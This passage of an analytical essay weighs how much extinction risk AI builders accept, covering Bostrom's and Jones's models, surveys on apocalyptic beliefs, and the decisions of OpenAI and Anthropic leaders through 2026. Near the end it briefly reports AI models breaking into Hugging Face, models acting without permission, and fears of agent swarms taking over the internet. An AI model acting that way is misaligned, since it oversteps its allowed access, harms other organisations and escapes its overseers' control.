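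Häggström also argues that the paper ignores what people actually want. He suspects that if ordinary people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. He has no survey to support this, but it is hard to imagine he is wrong about the 95 per cent. Many people also want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but only for those already alive, and he concludes that young people's concern for the old roughly cancels out old people's concern for the young.

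Häggström also objects to Bostrom's choice to leave out future generations. Bostrom says he is only exploring the person-affecting view, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom present reckless conclusions without having to defend them. This is a little harsh, because philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and Bostrom had already published the impersonal case. But a reader who remembers only the comparison with surgery could easily miss that the argument is limited to the person-affecting view. Häggström worries that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei to race ahead, even though he thinks Amodei is clever enough to see its flaws.

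In a footnote that shows how much the restriction matters, Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His simplest model therefore gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with 1,400 years for the survivors. Almost nobody would agree to kill most of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Yet for anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future, the gamble on extinction is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors.

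There may be other routes to a longer life, and Bostrom accepts that better medicine would change his answer. He writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people could expect to live to see it. But he treats this as a variation and does not estimate how likely it is. He also leaves out brain preservation, which could let a person wait for centuries if it worked. Sam Altman, who signed up to have his brain preserved, would have less reason to hurry than most people if he were confident in the procedure.

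### A larger reward and a longer wait

Bostrom (2003) had used a far larger reward to argue for patience. In *Astronomical Waste*, he estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies containing about ten trillion stars. If each star supported ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. If computers simulated the people instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

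Bostrom took this as a reason to put safety before speed, although it sounds like an argument for extreme haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste at most about one per cent of the time available. He concluded that lowering the risk of losing that future by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The two papers are consistent. In 2003 Bostrom mainly took the impersonal view, on which it doesn't matter whether the people who enjoy the future are alive today. He added that someone with a person-affecting view should emphasize speed more, because people now alive would need advanced technology to arrive before they died. The 2026 paper develops that remark in detail.

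The timing model can show how much depends on whose lives count. Suppose again that the risk of launching is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. For people now alive, about 2.5 per cent of the reward disappears every year, because that is how many of them die, and the best delay is about nine years. On the impersonal view, the deaths of particular people hardly reduce the reward. If only a billionth of it disappears each year, the same reasoning gives a delay of about 170 years, by which time the risk would be about one in a hundred million. (This is a rough extension of Bostrom's formula, not a result from either paper.)

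The case for waiting is weaker if something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021) modelled this problem in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a forerunner of Bostrom's timing model. If other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, the best delay in the same example would fall from about 170 years to 38, and the risk at launch would be just under 1 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He thought selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might not always make humanity safer.

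The impersonal view can be as demanding as the person-affecting one. It could require everyone alive to give up a cure for ageing to reduce an already tiny risk of extinction. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that such arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, and conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policies on them. Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. They care more about people now alive than about potential people in other galaxies, but they would still consider human extinction worse than the sum of eight billion deaths.

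### What infinite wealth is worth

AI could also make people rich, and in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction that would justify. He supposed that AI made the economy grow by 10 per cent a year and carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use, though he admits that he made up the second number. In his model, society should keep using AI until people value a year of life at ten times what they consume in a year. Americans now value it at about six times.

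How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to people, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, each doubling of income adds the same benefit, and society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer while accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have faced a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not start in either case.

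Jones then considered a single risk of extinction, taken at the moment society adopts AI. He compared fast growth with a singularity that makes everyone infinitely rich, and asked what would happen if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100. The highest acceptable risks were:

| What AI brings | Risk aversion about 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
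|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite wealth | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and halved death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite wealth and halved death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2, infinite wealth justifies only a 7 per cent risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much good money can do. The average American is already six-sevenths of the way to that limit, and ordinary growth would close part of the gap anyway. Longer life has no such limit, so doubling it justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. This helps explain why Bostrom's thresholds, which are for longer life rather than wealth, are so high.

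Jones's results also show that giving more weight to future generations can raise the acceptable risk of extinction as well as lower it. When AI brought infinite wealth alone, giving them much more weight lowered the acceptable risk from 7 per cent to 3. When AI also halved the death rate, the same change raised it from 30 per cent to 91, because an enormous number of future people would then live longer.

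The second result seems to conflict with *Astronomical Waste*, where concern for future people justified waiting millions of years, mainly because Jones's society must adopt AI now or never. Caution therefore means giving up the longer lives for good. If the society could wait until AI was safer, future people could have both the longer lives and a better chance of existing. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing is best in some cases.

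Jones warns that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10 per cent of the population, the same problem Bostrom raises in his footnote. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

All these thresholds also treat the danger at the time of the choice as fixed, but people can pay to reduce it. Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. In most of his scenarios, this justified spending at least 1 per cent of national output every year on making AI safer, even with no weight on future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly find that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on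 preventing catastrophes, without appeal to the distant future.

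## Do apocalyptic beliefs make people accept more risk?

Bostrom and Jones calculated how much risk of extinction might be worth taking, but few people use a formula to make such decisions. Someone who expects the world to end soon might take more risks because they have little left to lose, or fewer because the danger feels real. Psychologists and political scientists have tried to find out which happens.

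Their results make sense only if one distinguishes risk perception, which is how large a person thinks a danger is, from risk tolerance, which is how much harm, or chance of harm, the person will accept. A chief executive who builds a dangerous machine because he thinks it is safe has low risk perception, while one who builds it believing that it may well kill everyone has high risk tolerance.

### Five beliefs about the end

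*End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Earlier psychologists had mostly asked people only whether the end was near, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026). Billet's team ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada to develop a questionnaire that measures five beliefs separately: how near the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control the respondent has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

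The team then surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They registered their hypothesis and analysis plan in advance, so they could not change either to suit the data without disclosing it. Each respondent read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Respondents rated how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The three extreme actions were spending 10 per cent of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order (Felton 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*).

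Nearly 29 per cent of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explains that some people mean human extinction by this, others the collapse of civilisation, and others a transformation that may lead to a utopia. A developer who expects the singularity could agree in the last sense.

The researchers' universities and the press report these links between the five beliefs and people's responses to risk. A dash means they report no link.

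| Belief | Perceived danger | Risk tolerance | Support for extreme action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end is near | Higher | – | Higher |
| Humans will cause it | Higher | – | Higher |
| God will cause it | – | – | Lower |
| I have some control over it | – | Higher | Higher |
| It will be good | – | Higher | Higher |

The reports differ slightly on the belief that humans will cause the apocalypse. Petrova links it only to perceived danger, while *Apocalypse now*, from the lead author's university, UC Irvine, also links it to extreme action.

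Together, the beliefs explained about 15 per cent of the variation in perceived danger and 16 per cent in risk tolerance, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). That is a lot for a set of survey questions, but it leaves most of the variation to other causes. Political conservatism explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in people's beliefs about the end of the world. StudyFinds compares this with the first two figures, which is misleading because those measure responses to risk.

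### Welcoming the end and fighting it

People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, but they also backed more extreme action to prevent disaster. This is odd because people who welcome the end would seem to have little reason to accept martial law to stop it. Petrova reports that the researchers were also puzzled. They checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking could explain the result, and neither did.

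One possible explanation is that both answers express a willingness to live through upheaval. Overthrowing the government is an enormous risk, but someone who expects a better world afterwards may mind the upheaval less. Billet told DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe that their own actions matter and that a utopia will follow. This explains the support for revolution better than the support for spending a tenth of GDP, which is expensive but not very frightening.

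A more mundane explanation is that some people agree with most survey statements, which would raise their scores for both risk tolerance and extreme action. This can't be the full explanation, though, because people who agreed that God would cause the end of the world were less likely to agree with extreme action.

The survey can't show that any of these beliefs cause people to accept more risk. The researchers randomly assigned which risk each person read about, but not what each person believed about the end of the world. People who already fear AI may conclude from that fear that the end is near. Or a taste for drama may lead someone both to look forward to an apocalypse and to take danger less seriously. The researchers adjusted for several such traits, including neuroticism and political conservatism, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured. To establish cause, an experimenter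 would have to change what some people believe about the end of the world and see whether their tolerance for risk changed.

The results are somewhat hard to apply to AI leaders. If the five groups were equal in size, only about 280 people answered questions about technology, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. Respondents with no religion also tended to expect the end of the world later and not to see it as good, so an executive who expects a wonderful transformation within ten years would be unusual among the secular respondents. The link between expecting a good end and tolerating risk may come mostly from people who trust God to bring that end about.

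The respondents were also describing the risks they would accept for themselves. The head of an AI company helps decide what risks everyone else must accept, and people may be willing to take more or less risk on others' behalf than on their own.

### The Second Coming and the climate

Political scientists had already asked whether expecting the end makes people neglect the future. *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future* (Barker and Bearce, 2013) studied American attitudes to climate change. In the survey, 56 per cent of people said they believed that Jesus would return to earth someday. These believers were less likely than others to agree strongly that global warming required immediate government action. Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy* quotes the effect as "more than 12 percent".

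Barker and Bearce explained this by time horizons. People who believe the world will end at a set time see no point in protecting it for distant generations. The argument would apply to AI developers too, because someone who expects the singularity in 2035 has little reason to worry about a problem that will become serious in 2080. They might expect that AI will have solved it by then, or that nobody will be alive to suffer from it.

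The Religion Dispatches article, by a researcher who had spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians about the climate, gives good reasons to doubt the explanation. The statement about global warming bundled several claims together, including one about the government, which many of the interviewees distrusted on everything. People in all nine focus groups also thought scientists were predicting an apocalypse, and they rejected the prediction because they believed only the Bible could foretell one. They could therefore have disagreed with the statement without being indifferent to the future.

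A more serious problem is that people can believe Jesus will return without believing he will return soon. Most people in the focus groups believed only that he would return someday, and they had bank accounts and sent their children to college. Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation* adds that few secular people expect humanity to last forever either. Barker and Bearce's argument only requires believers to expect a shorter future than other people do, but their question did not measure this.

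The interviewer did find apathy in one small-town Pentecostal church whose members thought the end was close. One member said she didn't want polar bears to die, but called it "just a part of the world coming to an end" and said there was nothing anyone could do. This seems to contradict Billet's survey, in which people who thought the end was near supported more extreme action. UC Irvine presents the survey result as a challenge to the idea that believers in the apocalypse care less about the future.

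The two findings are consistent if people's willingness to act depends on who they think controls the end. The Pentecostals thought God had already decided, so believing the end was near gave them no reason to act. People who expect a disaster soon have a strong reason to act if they think humans are causing it. Barker and Bearce's single question could not separate these beliefs, because the Second Coming is both an act of God and, for most Christians, good news.

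Later research on religion and climate change hasn't settled the question. Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon (2026), in *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, analysed survey data from 28 countries. People who regularly attended religious services generally saw less risk in climate change, while which religion they belonged to made a limited difference that varied by country. The data did not cover beliefs about the end of the world, and Saunders and colleagues call the existing evidence on those beliefs mixed. In one study they cite, young evangelicals saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal and generally had pro-environmental attitudes. If practice matters more than doctrine, AI researchers' views of risk may depend more on the people around them than on the beliefs they profess, as the research on ritual and cohesion also suggests.

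Barker and Bearce were mainly worried about voters. Nature World News (2013) quotes their argument that institutions such as the Senate filibuster often let a minority block what the majority wants. The leader of an AI company doesn't need such institutions to have influence, so a belief that would be politically harmless in one voter could matter a great deal if the leader held it.

### Reminders of God

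Experiments can show cause and effect in a way surveys can't, because the experimenter decides who receives the treatment. In *Anticipating divine protection*, Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015) tested whether reminding people of God makes them take more risks. They reasoned that people think of God as a protector, so a reminder should make danger seem smaller.

In one experiment, 61 people made sentences out of scrambled words. For half of them, some of the words were religious, such as "divine" or "spirit". Everyone then rated how likely they were to take each of 40 risks, on a scale from one to five. Those who had seen the religious words averaged 2.61 and the others 2.32. In another experiment, 136 people could earn an extra 25 cents by looking at very bright colours, which the researchers falsely warned might damage their eyes. After reading a paragraph about God, 95.5 per cent took the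 risk, compared with 84.3 per cent of those who read about something else.

Kupor's team also placed advertisements on a social network, which displayed them about 450,000 times. Adding "God knows what you're missing!" increased clicks on an advertisement for skydiving but reduced clicks on one for learning how to bribe people. They concluded that reminders of God encourage only risks that carry no moral stigma.

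If this had held up, critics of AI could have argued that an engineer who keeps calling the future machine a god might come to feel protected by it and so take risks he would otherwise avoid. They could have cited Levandowski's hope that the machine would treat people as "beloved elders" as an example.

The effect did not replicate. Gervais and colleagues (2020), in *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking*, repeated the first two experiments with 1,104 people after consulting two of the original researchers. In one, the effect was about a quarter of its original size and could easily have been chance. In the other, people who had seen the religious words were slightly less willing to take a risk, but this difference could also have been chance. The old and new data combined were about 11 times more likely if the reminders had no effect than under a standard assumption that they had one.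 FORRT's database entry *Anticipating Divine Protection* lists another failed replication, by Boyce and colleagues in 2023.

Gervais's team did not repeat the advertising experiment and could not rule out a very small effect. But most of the original results had only just reached statistical significance, which is suspicious when so many studies in a row succeed. This research is therefore a poor basis for any claim about AI laboratories. The experimenters also changed what people were thinking about for only a few minutes, whereas a developer may have believed in superintelligence for twenty years.

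In experiments for *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues gave people an article predicting the end of humanity. Those who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the prediction less than other people did. Lifshin told PsyPost that such a belief can give people "psychological protection". Confidence in mind uploading might similarly protect someone like Altman, who expects a copy of his brain to survive him.

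In three further studies, however, Lifshin's team led believers to think about symbolic immortality, or living on through such things as one's children, work or country. This made them more resistant to evidence that humanity would end, perhaps because nobody would be left to remember them. The founder of a famous company has a large legacy that human extinction would erase. These studies also measured whether people accepted a prediction, and a person can accept that humanity may end without being willing to risk it.

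### Values that people won't trade

Bostrom's and Jones's calculations assume that a person would accept a risk of extinction for a large enough benefit. Research on sacred values suggests that some people would refuse any such trade. A sacred value is something that a person will not exchange for money or other material gains. It need not be religious, and most parents, for example, would refuse to sell a child for any amount of money.

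The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues showed in 2000 that people dislike even the act of weighing a life against money. Participants read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on an operation to save a boy's life or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. They condemned a director who kept the money, and they thought less of one who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who saved him at once. Long deliberation made the director look better when the choice was between two boys.

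This may be why Häggström expects ordinary people to find it absurd to ask what risk of extinction they would accept for a life of 1,000 years. It may also explain why Bostrom's comparison with surgery is persuasive. The comparison weighs the lives that AI might end against the lives that ageing will end, so it is more like the choice between two boys than the choice between a boy and a million dollars. Someone who would never admit to risking humanity for profit could accept the same gamble to save the dying.

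In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They presented 601 Jewish settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinians with possible peace deals that required giving up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Adding a large sum of money made the people who held these things sacred angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. Their opposition softened when the other side also gave up something it held sacred, even though this brought no material benefit.

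Settlers and refugees have suffered and sacrificed for what they hold sacred, but most developers have become rich from working on AGI, so it is harder to tell whether building it is a sacred value for them or just a well-paid job. A founder who turns down money to keep working on AGI may expect to make more later. A better test would be whether he would give up the work for something he agreed was worth more.

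### What this predicts about AI leaders

The studies do not predict that belief in an approaching end makes people reckless in general. Leaders who think AGI is near, and that people will determine how it turns out, should see more danger than their colleagues and support more demanding measures against it. Those who think evolution or history has already settled the outcome should support fewer such measures. The view attributed to Larry Page, that digital life is the natural next step for the cosmos, is secular, but it could have much the same effect as the Pentecostals' belief that nobody could stop the end.

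Billet's survey suggests that leaders who expect a good ending and think they can help bring it about would tolerate the most risk and be the most willing to take drastic action. It doesn't show which action they would choose. One might campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, while another might race to build a safe one before anyone else builds a dangerous one. Avertive millennialists, who expect a perfected world once people have averted disaster, are the most likely to hold both beliefs. If Billet's result applies to them, an executive who warns of extinction but keeps building may be sincere about both his fear and his hope.

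If AGI is sacred to its developers, offering them money to slow down should fail and might make them more determined. A rival's promise to give up something equally important might work better. If it isn't sacred to them, they should respond to profits, fines and liability much as other executives do.

To test the main prediction, a researcher would have to compare leaders who agree about the size of the danger. Otherwise, an optimist who takes a risk he thinks is small would look the same as a believer who accepts a risk he thinks is large. The researcher could ask each leader privately what chance of human extinction would make him stop building. If those who expect paradise afterwards named higher figures than equally worried colleagues, the result from the American survey would probably apply to them too.

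## Have such beliefs changed the risks AI labs take?

Several AI company leaders have put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent or more and have kept building it. Elon Musk told a conference in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, but that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. In October 2023 Dario Amodei said on a podcast that the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation might be 10 to 25 per cent. Two years later he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Sam Altman usually avoids numbers, but in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of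 humanity".

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than ten per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. He was worried about future models that improve themselves, and called the risk from existing ones "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026).

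These figures are hard to compare, because "really, really badly" could include disasters that most people would survive. They are also rough. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. When the question covered only such an outcome caused by people losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10 per cent. The first danger includes the second, so the second can't be more likely, and the answers evidently depended on the wording.

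Even so, Axios points out that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of a plane crashing. Many AI leaders would reply that AGI will be built anyway, that everyone will be exposed to the risk, and that they can only influence who builds it.

### Inevitability and "better us"

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote in an email to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

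Amodei made this argument more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for AI is so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

If these arguments are right, a person can believe AI is very dangerous and still build it without being unusually tolerant of risk. Amodei's 25 per cent is the chance of a very bad outcome in a world where Anthropic exists. If he thinks the chance would be 30 per cent without Anthropic, then by his own estimate Anthropic's work makes people safer. Fearing his rivals more would also give him a stronger reason to compete with them.

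The argument is sensitive to something its supporters seldom estimate, which is how much an extra competitor speeds up the race. Suppose that a careless company would build superintelligence with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a careful newcomer would do it with a 20 per cent chance. If the newcomer has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 25 per cent. But if its arrival makes both companies hurry, and this adds five points to each company's risk, the overall risk goes back up to 30 per cent and the newcomer has achieved nothing. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones.)

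Being first may also not be enough. A careful company that builds a safe superintelligence helps only if something then stops a careless company from building a dangerous one a few months later.

Any AI company can also make the "better us" argument. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, observes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy such a machine morally. At most one of them can be the most responsible. Amodei seems partly aware of the problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him ranking AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments and admitting that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say.

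### The founding of OpenAI

The email to Musk makes OpenAI's founding the best-documented case of belief leading to action. Altman wrote it in private, before the company existed, to someone who shared his worry, so he had little reason to exaggerate for the public. In it, he also proposed that the technology belong to the world through some sort of non-profit.

Two years later, Altman's co-founders were still arguing in these terms. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis might create one, and Sutskever objected that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI would let Musk do the same. This dispute would have made little sense if they had thought they were starting an ordinary software company. But Sutskever also asked Altman in the email whether AGI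 was truly his primary motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. Outsiders should be cautious about judging Altman's motives, since even his co-founders were unsure of them.

The belief led OpenAI to enter, as another well-funded competitor, a field that DeepMind had led almost alone, which probably brought AGI nearer. But it also led OpenAI to include an unusual clause in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause, although two of its rivals have talked about AGI arriving within roughly two years.

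### Anthropic's bet

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. They too started a company because they feared what others would do with the technology.

Such beliefs at first led Anthropic to hold back a model. It had trained a version of Claude by the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 the company said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the model was less far ahead of what the public could already use. Anthropic probably gave up a large commercial advantage by waiting, since OpenAI became a household name in the winter of 2022–23.

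Anthropic's caution didn't last. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, the company told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In February 2026 it dropped its 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

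The same fear of a race could have justified either holding back before one began or staying near the front once it had. Anthropic's estimate of the danger did not fall between 2022 and 2026, so its growing willingness to compete must have had another cause, most obviously ChatGPT and the rivals that followed.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Many people saw OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023 as a conflict between those who feared AGI and those who wanted to sell it. On Friday the 17th, the board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

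There are reasons to think belief played a part. Sutskever had burned an effigy of a deceptive AGI the year before. In their letter, employees said the board had told executives that letting the company, worth tens of billions of dollars, be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Over that weekend the board also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic.

The documents about Altman's dismissal, however, mostly concern his honesty. Sutskever had written the directors a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Helen Toner, a director, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm's review found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, but OpenAI published only a summary of it,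 and Altman had already returned as CEO by then.

Toner said that some of the inaccurate information was about safety procedures. The directors may therefore have cared more about being misled because they thought AGI was dangerous. But boards in other industries also dismiss chief executives they don't trust, so it is hard to say that this board would have acted differently without that belief.

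The employees' revolt is just as hard to interpret. Many had joined for the mission, and they wrote in their letter that the board was undermining it. They were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would probably have collapsed without Altman.

### What insiders said in 2026

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September 2026 drew more than 110 million views, wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would be as responsible. If he is right, failure to see the risks explains why people at OpenAI take them, but not why people at Anthropic do.

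Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity vested, so he gained nothing by making Anthropic sound powerful, and his sincerity is hard to doubt. Samuel Marks supported his claim that people are more afraid in private than they admit in public, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

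Coxon's account is much weaker as evidence about particular decisions. He trained models and did not run either company. Fortune (2026) quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who complained that Coxon offered no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct. He described an atmosphere instead. Bengio quotes him telling TIME that colleagues had accepted that "the whole race is happening" and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down. Their attitude resembles that of the Pentecostals who thought nobody could stop the end, except that the engineers were helping to bring it about.

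David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI weeks later, also blamed the company's culture. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures are growing with the models' abilities. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one mistake could not cause a disaster.

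Robinson's complaint, which has nothing to do with religion, fits Coxon's description of OpenAI. For decades, software companies have released unfinished products and fixed them later. Engineers with that habit might take excessive risks with AI even if they had never heard of the singularity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply had some substance, since that same week OpenAI shelved a new version of its model Astra that had failed its safety tests.

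Bengio went further than either of them on 8 October, when he asked researchers who put safety first, in a letter, to leave the leading companies. He described his own past as an example of motivated reasoning, in which he believed what he needed to believe to continue with work he loved. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and he said in the letter that it needed people. He says little about one drawback of his advice, which is that if the most worried researchers leave, the least worried will make the decisions. Paul Christiano did the opposite in the week that Coxon resigned. He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, although he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment.

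Häggström makes the most personal charge. He thinks the last paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology* shows that Amodei sees himself as "a kind of superhero" leading humanity to a glorious future. He suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, and that such a man might launch a singularity without asking anyone's consent. Amodei does write grandly in that paragraph, predicting "impossibly hard" years and ending with a warning that there is no time to lose. But he makes humanity the hero, expecting it to find the strength it needs at the last minute, and he had earlier criticised people who cast themselves as prophets. Häggström may be right about Amodei's character, but he would need better evidence than a rousing last paragraph, since many chief executives would have written one about something much less important.

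### The call to slow down

Amodei called for a substantial slowdown on 12 September 2026, eight months after calling one untenable and four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Altman and Musk agreed within the day. So did Hassabis, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days before.

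If inevitability had been an article of faith, an incident should not have changed it so quickly. Puel (2026), introducing a French translation of the essay, asked whether Amodei was changing his doctrine. The change is smaller than it looks, because in January he already hoped that denying chips to China would give democracies time to be careful. In September he promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees regardless of what others did, but he wanted every other measure to come through coordination. That is consistent with still believing that nobody can usefully stop alone.

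Pressure had also come from employees of leading AI companies. In July more than 1,100 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan puts the number above 1,300.

Critics saw a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic. Some of the proposals would indeed hurt Anthropic's rivals, especially the ones in China. Yet the heads of three direct competitors endorsed the plan, which they would be unlikely to do if it mainly helped Anthropic. (Berkowitz notes that Anthropic rents data centres from Musk, so his support wasn't entirely disinterested.)

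The companies' actions have been more mixed than their statements. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated models that had acted without permission. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, Bengio complained that companies admit to catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race.

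### Money, rivals and ambition

Money is the simplest alternative explanation for the race. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Musk's lawsuit also brought to light a private journal in which Brockman wrote in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" This is as direct a statement of motive at OpenAI as Altman's email about Google.

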